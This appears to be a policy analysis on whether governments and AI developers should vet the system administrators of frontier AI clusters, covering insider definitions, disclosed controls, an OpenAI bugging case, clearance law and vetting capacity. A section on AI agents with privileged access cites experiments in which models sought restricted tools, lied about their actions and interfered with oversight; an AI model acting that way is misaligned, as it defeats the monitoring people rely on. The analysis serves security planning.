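Reactors and power grids suit this kind of rule because they change slowly. A reactor operator's duties change little from year to year, so a regulator can name the job and expect the name to stay accurate. PTI's work is even slower, since it normally uses the root key at only four ceremonies a year and does most of the work by hand.

Large AI clusters are much less stable. While training one of its Llama 3 models in 2024, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Engineers may need new access quickly to deal with such faults. CIP-004 lets electricity companies relax some requirements in emergencies, including equipment failures, but an AI developer with the same exception could end up using it almost every day.

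The best way around this is to separate a person's eligibility from their current access, as the clearance system does. A developer could vet a pool of administrators in advance, then grant or withdraw root access within that pool as often as the work required. An engineer outside the pool who needed access urgently would work under the supervision of someone in it. The nuclear rule makes a similar separation, since approval to enter a plant lasts for years but managers must review the list of people allowed into its most critical areas at least every 31 days. An AI developer could use its identity system to run an equivalent check every night.

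Deciding what counts as a dangerous act is a separate difficulty. Engineers know which equipment a saboteur would have to damage to release radiation, so they can work out which jobs give someone the opportunity. A developer can do the same for copying weights or turning off the logs, since both depend on identifiable systems and permissions.

The administrators who could steal a model are much easier to list than everyone who could corrupt it through its training data or describe a valuable technique to a rival. Rules based on privileges would therefore identify most of those administrators but miss many of the researchers who could do these other kinds of harm.

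## What frontier AI developers disclose about administrators and insiders

AI developers mostly write their own insider rules and choose how much of them to publish, whereas nuclear plants and electricity companies follow rules written by others. Anthropic has been unusually frank about the limits of its protection. In February 2026 it acknowledged that its security standard did not cover "sophisticated" insiders. It had earlier defined these as people who can reach the systems that process its models' weights, a group that must include many of its administrators.

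### The insiders Anthropic leaves out

Anthropic's main safety document is its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Earlier versions defined AI Safety Levels, each a set of protections for models above a certain capability. The company first applied the third level, ASL-3, to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

ASL-3 security is meant to prevent theft of the weights by criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and state hackers who are not specifically targeting Anthropic. But version 2.2 of the policy, which took effect that same month, divided employees into two groups. According to the definitions quoted in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, a "basic" insider has no access to systems that process model weights, while a "sophisticated" insider "has persistent access or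 can request time-limited access" to them. Anthropic promised robust controls against basic insiders but put sophisticated insiders, and any insider working for a state, out of scope.

The definition of a "sophisticated" insider depends on access, not skill, so the word is misleading. The definition covers a cluster engineer with root access to a training machine, even on the first day of the job. It also covers a site-reliability engineer who normally has an ordinary account but can request higher rights during a fault. Temporary access makes theft harder, but people who have it are still outside the group that Anthropic promised to guard against.

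Other administrators are harder to classify. Someone who manages laptops probably counts as a basic insider. A system administrator who controls the company's accounts may not currently have access to the weights but be able to grant it, and the definition does not make clear which group that person is in. Many researchers are also sophisticated insiders because they run their work on the same machines. The exclusion therefore covers much of the technical staff and does not single out administrators as the greater risk.

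Before May 2025, Anthropic explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the reasons for widening the exclusion. Anthropic was mainly worried that large numbers of people might use a model without safeguards to make chemical or biological weapons, and it thought they were more likely to trick a public model into ignoring its safeguards than to get a stolen one. It also argued that the few employees able to steal a model added little to the risk. For models that can do AI research, it was more concerned about sabotage by the AI itself.

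The argument about numbers is weak, because a single employee posting the weights online would give everyone an unguarded model. It is stronger when the thief keeps the model or sells it to one buyer, although that buyer could be a hostile state.

Anthropic gave a different reason in its February 2026 Risk Report, a periodic assessment of the dangers its models pose. It wrote that defending against sophisticated insiders would take investments "beyond what we've currently achieved" (quoted in Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*). In 2025, the company had argued that its models did not yet warrant this protection.

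Version 3.4 of the policy, in force since 8 July 2026, contains neither definition. It sets out what Anthropic thinks every developer should be able to show once AI can fully automate, or otherwise dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams. For example, a developer should be able to show that even malicious insiders "with maximal levels of access" would get little help from its models in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require strong controls on all staff, including the chief executive and the "most privileged technical employees".

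That phrase plainly covers administrators, though Anthropic names the chief executive alongside them. The recommendation is mostly about insiders misusing a model rather than copying it. A separate recommendation on theft calls for security at roughly RAND's SL4. Anthropic presents both as ambitions for the whole industry and writes that it cannot commit to following them on its own.

### Anthropic's published controls

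A developer can exclude these insiders from a security claim and still restrict them. Anthropic (2026) continues to publish a list of security measures from October 2024, which it called non-binding, though it said many were already in place. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the measures it had introduced by May 2025, chiefly against non-state attackers. The company told the Financial Times that its personnel vetting was strict, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026).

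| Control | What Anthropic has described | Question for an outsider to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by several people | Two people must authorise access to the weights | Does this bind someone with root access to a machine that is already running a model? |
| Short sessions | A plan to replace standing access with temporary access, after a hardware login, a stated reason and a colleague's approval | How many people can request it? |
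| Limits on outgoing data | A cap on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights | Who can raise the cap? |
| Monitoring | Automatic alerts on access to the weights, and decoy copies of them | Who can edit the alerts, and who knows which copies are decoys? |
| Staff screening | "Strict" vetting, with no published detail in that statement | Do administrators get a deeper check than other staff? |

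The first two controls would have obstructed several of the administrators in earlier sections. Schulte, for example, relied on an old session that nobody had closed. Anthropic also planned to have its security team review every change to its infrastructure, which would make it harder for an engineer to weaken a system quietly. That plan gives the security team more power, so its own members would need a reviewer too.

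Anthropic's most ambitious plan is for monitoring. In version 3.4, the company commits to reaching an "eyes on everything" state, in which it keeps central logs of all critical AI development and uses AI to search them for threats, including worrying behaviour by human insiders and AI systems. AI can review far more records than a security team can, but only the records that reach it. The plan does not specify who will run the logging system.

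*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary, notes that Anthropic's offline monitoring, which reviews activity after the event, still did not cover all employees or all usage on sensitive clusters. An unobserved administrator could do the most harm on those clusters. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic reports extending offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier AI agents. This extension is useful, but it doesn't cover an engineer who logs in to a machine directly and types commands without using an agent.

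### What OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have described

OpenAI states in its Preparedness Framework, the equivalent of Anthropic's policy, that safeguards must withstand malicious actors "either internal or external". The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework discusses measures for internal use where a model might undermine human control. Delaney and colleagues cite both as evidence that developers recognise threats from inside. OpenAI's wording would cover administrators but does not distinguish them from other employees, and Google DeepMind's passage is more about the AI than the staff.

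OpenAI told Reuters that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate code repositories with strict access controls, and that its model weights are not in its main repository.

Some of the new restrictions are physical. Constantin cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI screens off parts of its offices with "tented spaces" and turnstiles. Meta houses its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. These barriers would hinder a curious colleague or an executive, but would do much less to stop an administrator who can reach the same systems over the network.

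Regulators may learn more than the public. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish, and follow, a framework that covers the risks of using their own models internally. Delaney and colleagues explain that neither law sets a minimum standard for the framework. The European Union's code of practice goes further by requiring developers that sign it to protect against insider threats and describe their security measures to the EU's AI Office. A company could satisfy all these rules without telling the public how it treats its administrators.

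### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The company concluded that the recorder had been there for about two days and that its contents were encrypted.

The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen who had worked at OpenAI as an engineer since July 2025. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) describes security footage that shows him on several dates near a room where he had no authority to enter or attend meetings. He is charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison.

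Prosecutors later told the court that Alfozan was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who had repeatedly tried to recruit him for a new AI venture. They also said that a Saudi military official had paid for his wife and son to leave the country the day after his arrest. ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026) also reports his lawyers' statements that he had bought the family's original tickets more than two weeks before the alleged bugging, that the family planned to spend his paternity leave in Saudi Arabia, and that he was about to have his interview for US citizenship.

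Although the discovery of the recorder is well established, Alfozan's guilt is not. Prosecutors had not explained what he might have wanted to do with the recordings, and the charge does not accuse him of working for the Saudi government.

If the allegations are true, the insider needed no special computer rights. He allegedly planted the recorder during a few minutes alone in a room, and used an AI tool available to OpenAI's employees to find out which executives were visiting Saudi Arabia and who was likely to meet its ministers. The Justice Department called him simply an engineer when it announced the charge, so he may or may not have been an administrator.

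Vetting might have helped, since clearance investigators ask about foreign officials' attempts to recruit someone. But a programme limited to people with root access might never have covered him. Cheaper measures, such as a lock on the door or the regular sweeps for surveillance equipment on Anthropic's 2024 list, would have applied to everybody. The researchers interviewed for *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) drew a similar lesson, that AI companies need tighter controls on what employees can access.

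### Earlier warnings from OpenAI's staff

Some former OpenAI employees were not surprised by the discovery. Five people familiar with the company told Reuters that staff had been raising concerns about its security since before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022 (*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, AsiaOne, 2026). They said staff took these concerns to senior leaders and the board, and some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with competitors.

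Their most specific complaint was about a single repository that held most of the company's code. Anyone with access to it could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and untidiness once gave it some protection, but an AI agent can now search it quickly. The company also used to keep much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack.

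All five sources are anonymous, and some of what they describe is in the past. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security, and both the company and one of the sources said it had since restricted access to sensitive work. OpenAI's published reply did not include a denial that the shared repository exists.

If the five are right, ordinary engineers at OpenAI could read much of its code and many of its techniques, so administrators had less of an advantage over their colleagues in reaching these than the analysis of access would predict. OpenAI says it stores the weights separately, and the people who run that storage would have a much larger advantage in reaching them.

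The report also describes a rapid change in who does security work. In August 2026, Thibault Sottiaux, a senior product executive, reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to improve its security infrastructure. The move may well make the company safer, but it also means that many people may have gained access to security systems within weeks, and a government that had drawn up a vetting list in July would have needed a new one in September.

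### Former intelligence officers and insider-risk jobs

OpenAI and Anthropic have recruited from US intelligence and law enforcement. In August 2025, OpenAI made Aristedes Mahairas, who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its global head of corporate security. Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director, sits on its board. David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA, advises Anthropic on national security. According to the Financial Times, as reported by Constantin, Anthropic has also hired from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff.

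The number of counterintelligence jobs at Anthropic and OpenAI has grown quickly. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work between January and mid-November 2026, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (虎嗅网, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, attributes the count to the workforce data firm Revelio Labs and adds that OpenAI's figure rose from nine to 22 in a year. The Huxiu article does not make clear whether the firm counted people hired or posts advertised.

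The same article describes how OpenAI's job openings for insider-risk investigators have changed. In early 2024 the company asked for at least three years' experience and offered a salary of up to $275,000. By late 2026 it wanted a senior investigator with at least eight years' experience and a US security clearance, and offered up to $500,000. The clearance requirement favours people the government has already vetted for another job.

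These figures show that the companies are worried about insiders, but not which insiders are the most dangerous. Some of the increase would have happened anyway because the companies were growing. Together, the bugging case, the staff warnings and the hiring point to a problem broader than administrators, which is that too many kinds of employee can reach secrets they do not need. None of them shows by itself that administrators are the main danger.

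The hiring does add administrators, though. Investigators need access to logs, messages and personnel files, and they learn what the company monitors. Laatsch was himself an insider-threat specialist. Former intelligence officers may be very good at catching people like him, but a developer should still have someone else review the investigators' work.

In the filing it made before selling shares to the public, Anthropic also disclosed that it had already been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities". This describes something that has happened, although companies also have a legal incentive to list every conceivable risk in such a filing. An identity check is the natural response, and it makes sense for all new staff, since an impostor hired into a junior job could later move to a more senior one.

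### Administrators on other companies' payrolls

Anthropic's models run on machines owned by Amazon, Google and others, so a list of Anthropic's privileged employees would not include those companies' administrators.

It is unclear whether Anthropic's access-based definition of an insider included cloud providers' employees or only its own. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that "insiders" could not reasonably mean everyone at a partner company with access to the machines. On that reading, a dishonest cloud employee was an outsider whom ASL-3 was supposed to stop, and the post doubts that it could. On the opposite reading, that employee was a sophisticated insider, whom the security claim did not cover.

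Cloud providers have their own technical defences. Amazon says its Nitro System, the hardware and software that separate customers from the machines they rent, gives its staff no way to log in and read customers' data. If so, an Amazon administrator has far less power over a model than people would expect of an administrator. The protection is weaker against a technician who can tamper with the hardware, for the same reasons that limit confidential computing.

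Contractors can gain unauthorized access without being administrators. In April 2026, after an outside tip, Anthropic confirmed that a few workers at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a password that lets software use a model. They used it to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* adds that the route stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it led to a version of Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biological requests.

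Anthropic closed the route on the day it learned of it, and nobody took any weights, so the damage was much smaller than a theft would have caused. Still, neither the government nor, probably, Anthropic's recruiters had vetted these people, and they reached one of the company's most powerful models through a flaw that better engineering would have removed.

### AI agents with administrators' access

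Developers, including Anthropic, increasingly use AI agents to maintain their infrastructure. If agents take over routine repairs, fewer people may need root access, and the government could more thoroughly vet those who still do.

An AI agent that repairs machines needs its own privileges, and background checks don't cover it. If a developer replaces 40 engineers who have root access with 10 engineers and 200 agent accounts, it has fewer people to vet, but the number of accounts that could copy a model rises from 40 to 210.

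Some of the risk from those accounts comes from the people who control them. Anyone who can instruct an agent with root access, change its standing instructions or switch off its monitoring has much of the power of root. A researcher who has never administered a machine might be able to do one of these things, but a vetting list based on accounts held in people's own names would omit that researcher.

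The agent could also misbehave without anyone telling it to. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that organisations should treat an AI model with privileged access as an insider. It cites experiments in which models tried to gain access to restricted tools, lied about what they had done or interfered with oversight, but cautions that behaviour in such tests may not carry over to real use. The paper is about government agencies, where most insider-threat rules refer to "a person" or "personnel" and so may not apply to software. A company's rules could have the same gap.

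Pistillo and colleagues suggest rough equivalents to vetting for AI agents. An organisation can test a model in realistic conditions before giving it access, monitor it continuously, and limit what it can do in case both fail. In one respect this is better than vetting a person, because a tester can put copies of the model in the same tempting situation thousands of times. But if every agent runs on the same model, they may share the same flaw.

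### What is not public

Developers' statements leave out most of what a government would need to decide whom to vet first:

- how many people hold root access to each developer's training clusters, or could get it on request
- how many of those people work for cloud providers and other contractors
- which background checks administrators go through, and whether researchers go through the same ones
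- how often engineers bypass two-person approval in an emergency
- how many employees each company has investigated or dismissed over insider threats, and what jobs they held
- how many AI agents have privileged accounts, and who can direct them.

Delaney and colleagues want developers to give regulators approximate counts of the employees and contractors at each level of access. They would keep these figures confidential, because details of a company's defences could help a dishonest employee. They acknowledge that their proposals on insiders go beyond current industry practice.

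That is a good reason to keep quiet about where the decoys are or what triggers an alarm, but a weaker reason to withhold a rounded headcount. A foreign intelligence service might learn roughly how many people it could try to recruit, but it would still have to find out who they were. The government would learn whether vetting a developer's administrators meant investigating 50 people or 2,000.

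## The legal routes to vetting administrators, and how many people can be vetted

Even 2,000 investigations would be a small job for DCSA, the agency that does most of the government's vetting. The harder problem is that it has no ordinary way to investigate an AI developer's administrators.

### Why administrators fall outside the clearance system

A clearance requires a sponsor and a job that needs access to classified information, and a cluster engineer at a private developer usually has neither. The restriction stems from a 1994 law, now in the U.S. Code, in which Congress directed the president to set binding procedures for access to classified information. The clearance rules that followed deal with that access, however sensitive a person's other work may be.

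A developer cannot fix this by asking the government to classify its weights. Under the executive order on classification, officials can classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that someone produced for it. A model that a company trains with its own money for its own customers does not normally qualify. A version trained for an intelligence agency on secret documents would probably qualify, but it would be a small part of what the company's administrators manage.

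### A classified contract

The most established route starts with a contract. An agency that wants a developer to do classified work sponsors the company for a facility clearance, and the company can then request personal clearances for the staff who need them. The process includes a review of foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). The Department of Energy's *FOCI Facility Clearances and Classified Control* (2024) covers this review for that department's contractors. The review might be slow for a developer with large foreign investors.

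This route vets people for work on the contract, which may have little connection to the developer's most important systems. Suppose a developer installs its model on a classified network at the Pentagon. The engineers who maintain that copy need clearances, but those who run the commercial cluster where the company trained the model do not, even though they may be able to read the same weights.

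The company also cannot request clearances for everyone with root access as a precaution. The National Industrial Security Program, the government's "single integrated program to protect classified information" (Federal Register, 2020), limits contractors to the minimum number of clearances their work requires and bars them from building up a reserve of cleared staff. A pool of administrators vetted in advance would suit AI clusters well, but it would closely resemble the reserve that the program forbids.

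### Voluntary help under NSPM-11

President Trump opened a second route on 5 June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Section 4(c) gave the defence and energy secretaries, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the NSA 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to secure the most advanced AI. These partnerships "may include" sharing threat intelligence, testing defences together and "assisting with personnel vetting".

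A company can therefore decline to take part, and the agencies could satisfy section 4(c) by sharing intelligence without vetting anyone. The law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), also treats the partnerships as voluntary. The memorandum gives the agencies no new legal powers or money and does not specify which of a company's staff they should vet.

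The deadline fell on 3 October. Four days earlier, the White House unveiled an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with industry. According to Robles (2026), *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. That preference fits the approach of NSPM-11, but it doesn't establish that the order or the accord covers vetting. No agency appears to have announced a vetting programme for developers' staff, though one could exist, because neither intelligence agencies nor developers have much reason to publicise it.

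Just Security suggests that the government could help by giving the developer only a recommendation about a person's access and keeping any sensitive counterintelligence information to itself. This would protect the government's sources, but it would leave the employer to act on a warning without seeing the evidence behind it, and the engineer might lose a job without learning why.

The Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Greene v. McElroy* (1959). An engineer at a defence contractor lost his job after the government revoked his clearance, partly on the word of witnesses he could not question. The court ruled in his favour because neither Congress nor the president had explicitly authorised this procedure. A government recommendation to a willing employer is different because the employer makes the decision, but that distinction weakens the more closely developers follow the government's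 advice. A vetting programme of any size would therefore be safer with a proper right of appeal.

### What Congress has required

Congress has passed one relevant security provision, section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) reproduces the section. Gekker and colleagues cite it under the same title but as section 1627, apparently its number in an earlier bill.

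Section 1513 requires the Defense Department to develop a security framework for the AI it acquires, and then to use procurement rules to make contractors follow it. The definition of that AI includes its source code, model weights and the methods used to develop it. Covered contractors include companies that develop, store or host such a system, so the framework could apply to a developer's own clusters, which a facility clearance may not cover. A company that sells no AI to the department would not have to comply.

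It is uncertain whether the framework will require anyone to vet administrators. Section 1513 explicitly mentions insider threats only in relation to the department's own workforce. For contractors, the strictest requirements must provide protection similar to that of national security systems, the government's most sensitive computers. The people who run those computers normally need government vetting, so the department could require something comparable. But the same passage is about cybersecurity risks, so the department could instead require only technical defences.

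Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI* explains that the framework must build on the department's existing certification scheme for contractors' cybersecurity. That scheme already requires many contractors to screen people before letting them use systems that hold sensitive government information, but it largely lets each company decide how thorough the check is. The department must also weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development. Section 1513 requires a progress update to Congress by mid-June 2026 but sets no deadline for the framework itself.

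Bills introduced since then have concentrated on other measures, such as reporting requirements. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), introduced by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand in June, would require companies that supply frontier models to the Defense Department to report the theft of model weights within 72 hours, and to report attempts by foreign adversaries to use insiders. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes an October proposal for reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors.

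The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has 11 sections on AI, and none of their headings mentions vetting company staff. A House bill would have GAO audit how model weights are protected, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Incident reports and an audit could at least provide some of the missing facts about which insiders cause trouble.

### A law written for AI developers

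Congress could also create a vetting scheme that does not depend on classified information, like the one the Energy Department already has. The department's *Personnel Security* (2022) covers eligibility for access to classified information "and/or Special Nuclear Material", the plutonium and enriched uranium that a weapon could use. A law could similarly require people to be approved before they are able to copy the weights of the most capable models.

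Gekker and colleagues describe a lighter version, in which the government runs selected parts of a clearance investigation, such as checking for links to foreign intelligence, without granting a clearance. This seems the best fit for an administrator who will never read a secret document, because it focuses on what a private employer cannot find out. They also list what a law would have to specify, including which companies must take part, what happens to those that refuse, and how the government would protect any trade secrets it learned.

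The experts consulted for that paper ranked government background checks tenth for cost-effectiveness among possible AI security projects, but did not put them among the ten most important. Confidential computing and limits on what AI agents may do were both in the top ten for importance.

One large advantage of a statute over NSPM-11 is that developers could not opt out. This matters because the company with the weakest security may also be the least willing to let the government vet its staff.

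### Checks by the employer

An employer can start vetting its own administrators immediately, but state law limits how it does so. Most frontier developers are headquartered in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act applies when an employer hires an outside firm to investigate someone's background. The employer must disclose the nature and scope of the investigation in writing, get the person's written permission, and let them request a copy of the report.

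Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation concerned with economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these rules can stop companies from checking for foreign influence (Just Security). An applicant working for a foreign intelligence service could use the report to learn what investigators knew and which contacts they had missed.

The objection is fair, but the right to a copy also protects honest people. Background checks mix up people with similar names and include outdated records, and often only the person being checked can spot the mistake. The Just Security proposal would have Congress override California's procedural rules only for defined sensitive AI jobs. A narrower change would let the employer withhold the counterintelligence findings while still disclosing the credit and criminal records. California's rules are also looser when an employer suspects someone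 of misconduct, so they hinder routine screening more than the investigation of a particular engineer.

Federal law also generally bars employers from rejecting people because of their national origin, and often because of their citizenship, unless a law or government contract requires it. A developer acting alone cannot rely on that exception, but a government scheme could provide it.

### Foreign nationals

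Foreign nationals normally cannot hold a clearance. In rare cases the government lets one see limited classified information, but this exception could not be used to vet a whole team. Nobody has published how many administrators at AI developers are foreign citizens. Just Security cites an estimate that roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. That figure is a poor guide to how many administrators a citizenship rule would exclude, because many of those researchers are American citizens and infrastructure teams may have a different makeup.

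Help under NSPM-11 does not depend on citizenship, so it could be most valuable for these engineers. But an intelligence agency may have no information about an applicant who grew up overseas, and that is less reassuring than a clean record in a country whose police and banks will answer questions.

Export rules can also restrict foreign employees' access. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States legally counts as an export to that person's country. On 12 June 2026, a week after the president signed NSPM-11, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to release Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide. Its own foreign employees also lost access, whatever their record, until the department lifted the controls on 30 June.

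Vetting is a less drastic option. Firms in other industries use technology control plans, which specify who may access controlled material and under what conditions. Under one set of export rules, for example, nationality alone does not bar a person from access. The company may instead screen for regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with those countries' officials, or business ties there.

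Such plans restrict controlled material to a few people. It is fairly easy to keep the material from a researcher whom the company can exclude from weapons-related tests, but harder to keep it from an administrator whose root access reaches everything on the machine. Some foreign administrators may therefore need an export licence as well as vetting. Each application covers one person, who must stay away from the controlled work while waiting for a decision. For Chinese citizens, the rules on military technology presume refusal, so good vetting results would not be enough.

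### The size of the queue

DCSA's investigators have the capacity to take on AI administrators. The agency carried out 142,800 Top Secret-level investigations and 426,400 Secret-level ones in the fiscal year ending September 2025, according to testimony to a House committee (Overbaugh 2026, *Overbaugh Written Statement*).

Nobody has counted the administrators, so comparing this with their number requires an assumption. Suppose that five American developers each have between 50 and 2,000 people with privileged access, or 250 to 10,000 in all. DCSA averaged about 390 Top Secret-level investigations a day in fiscal 2025, so 250 people would be less than a day's work and 10,000 would be about 26 days' work. Vetting cloud companies' administrators would add to the total, though many of them could never reach a frontier model.

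The Performance Accountability Council reports that about 121,000 cases were pending at the end of June 2026, 20,000 more than three months earlier but less than half the 259,000 pending in September 2024. Its supplementary figures put the total above 152,000 for the same quarter, with no explanation for the difference. The council attributes the recent growth to follow-up inquiries from continuous vetting and a surge of requests from the military and other agencies. An extra 10,000 cases would lengthen the queue by 7 or 8 percent, depending on which total is right.

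Investigations have also become faster. In the quarter to June 2026, they took an average of 82 days for Top Secret-level cases and 57 days for Secret-level ones. The council used to report only the fastest 90 percent of cases, and by that measure Top Secret-level investigations fell from 157 days to 67 in nine months. The improvement is recent; GAO found that Top Secret clearances took progressively longer from fiscal 2022 to 2025.

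### Investigators, adjudicators and sponsors

The investigation is only part of the wait. ClearanceJobs reports DCSA's average times for people who work at companies, in days:

| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 | 20 |
| Investigation | 59 | 97 |
| Adjudication | 117 | 126 |
| Total | 197 | 243 |

Adjudication takes longer than the investigation at both levels, so hiring more investigators would not remove the longest delay. ClearanceJobs' *How long does it take to get a clearance* (2026) found that adjudication was already slowing in the last quarter of 2025, before DCSA changed how it measures time.

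Automation may help. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that DCSA is using AI to make small decisions in background checks and pass the results to a person. A separate service automatically adjudicates simpler cases for 39 of a planned 68 agencies. An engineer with a clean record and no foreign ties might benefit, but one with parents in Shanghai and a brother in a state-owned company would still need an experienced adjudicator. AI developers probably employ more people with such ties than most defence contractors do.

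The sponsor's part takes only about 20 days, but the table includes only people who have a sponsor. Administrators whose employers have no classified contract have not entered the process. The lack of a sponsor is the main constraint at present, and more money for DCSA would not relieve it. A new scheme would also need someone to make the decisions. DCSA's adjudicators handle cases for the Defense Department and cleared companies, so Congress or the president would have to expand their role, create another body or leave the final decision to the employer.

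The national queue is therefore little reason for the government to restrict vetting to administrators. Adding the researchers who can read a model's weights would not overwhelm DCSA. These staff would be too few to lengthen the queue, but they would still have to wait in it. A Top Secret decision takes about eight months on average, much longer than OpenAI took to move a quarter of its production engineers into security work.

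Agencies handle the delay with interim clearances and other preliminary decisions, which take an average of 24 days for high-risk jobs and 11 for moderate-risk ones. About 80 percent of people start work on a preliminary decision, according to the Performance Accountability Council, though only about half of agencies supplied data. A developer could do the same but withhold root access until the final decision. If it granted root access after 24 days, a new engineer would have access to the weights for several months before anyone had reviewed the full file.

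Price is a smaller obstacle. In recent years, DCSA has charged agencies between $5,000 and $6,000 for each Top Secret-level investigation and several hundred dollars for each Secret-level one. Investigating all 10,000 people in the high estimate at the Top Secret level would cost $50 million to $60 million, which is little compared with what developers spend on a single cluster. The Defense Department pays for investigations of its contractors' employees, but NSPM-11 does not settle who would pay for engineers at a developer without a Defense Department contract.

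## Whether administrators should be vetted first

The government could afford to investigate every administrator at the leading AI developers, and many of the researchers too, but not all at once. Nor can a developer keep half its engineers away from the clusters while they wait. The sensible approach is to start with the investigations likely to prevent the most harm.

### What one investigation is worth

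For one person over one year, the expected benefit of an investigation is:

chance of betrayal × damage × chance that other controls fail × share of betrayals that vetting prevents

"Other controls" means everything else that might stop the person, from two-person approval to an alert colleague. Because the terms multiply, a very low value for any one of them makes the investigation nearly worthless. For example, investigating an engineer who could in theory ruin the company is a poor use of time if a colleague must approve everything the engineer does before it takes effect.

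The evidence for the four terms is uneven. Counts of past insiders do not show which job has the higher chance of betrayal, and nobody has measured the share of betrayals that vetting prevents, so the fairest starting point is to use the same figures for administrators and researchers on both terms. The analysis of access is more informative about the other two terms, damage and how often controls would fail, and the two jobs differ on these.

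Every number in the following example is invented. Damage is in arbitrary units, with 100 for the worst an insider could do.

| | Chance of betrayal in a year | Damage | Chance that controls fail | Share vetting prevents | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator | 1 in 2,000 | 100 | 60% | 30% | 0.009 |
| Researcher | 1 in 2,000 | 40 | 30% | 30% | 0.0018 |
| Administrator under two-person control | 1 in 2,000 | 100 | 10% | 30% | 0.0015 |

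Without two-person control, investigating an administrator prevents five times as much expected damage as investigating a researcher, but with it, investigating the researcher prevents slightly more. The two investigations prevent equal expected damage when controls fail against administrators 12 percent of the time, so who should be vetted first depends on how often each developer's controls fail, which outsiders rarely know.

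The order could also change if researchers were more likely than administrators to betray the company. They would have to be five times as likely to do so to rank equally with administrators who work without two-person control. CERT's cases of intellectual-property theft make it plausible that researchers are more likely to betray the company, but don't show by how much.

A developer could replace at least one of the guesses with a measurement. Nevo proposes quarterly exercises in which government teams attack important AI systems, sometimes starting with an insider's login. If testers using an administrator's account extracted the weights in six of ten attempts, the developer could roughly estimate that controls fail 60 percent of the time. Repeating the test with a researcher's account could provide a figure for comparison.

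The number of people in a group does not affect this ranking, because investigating one administrator prevents the same expected damage whether the company has 50 administrators or 2,000. Group size matters because it determines whether the government can vet everyone in the group. Suppose a developer has 200 administrators and 1,000 researchers, and the government can investigate 300 people. Vetting all the administrators and 100 researchers would prevent 1.98 units of damage a year. Vetting 300 researchers instead would prevent 0.54 units and still leave most of the researchers unvetted.

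### The case for administrators

Security specialists have singled out administrators for at least two decades. In *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats*, Cappelli, Moore and Shimeall (2005) advised employers to "use extra caution with system administrators and privileged users". The case for caution is now stronger in one respect for AI developers, because a single administrator may be able to copy an asset worth billions of dollars.

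Administrators are probably also easier to replace than leading researchers, which matters because vetting turns away some honest people. A developer that wrongly rejects a good cluster engineer can usually hire another from a cloud company or a bank, whereas only a handful of people may understand a particular line of research. But few engineers anywhere have run a cluster of the largest size, and an engineer who knows how a particular one fails may be about as hard to replace as a researcher.

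The remaining argument is that administrators control the safeguards against everyone else. An administrator who switches off the monitoring could raise the chance that controls fail against researchers from 30 percent to 60 percent. In the example, the 1,000 researchers would produce one betrayal every two years on average. Leaving the monitoring off for a year would add about 6 units of expected damage, far less than the 100 units the administrator could cause directly.

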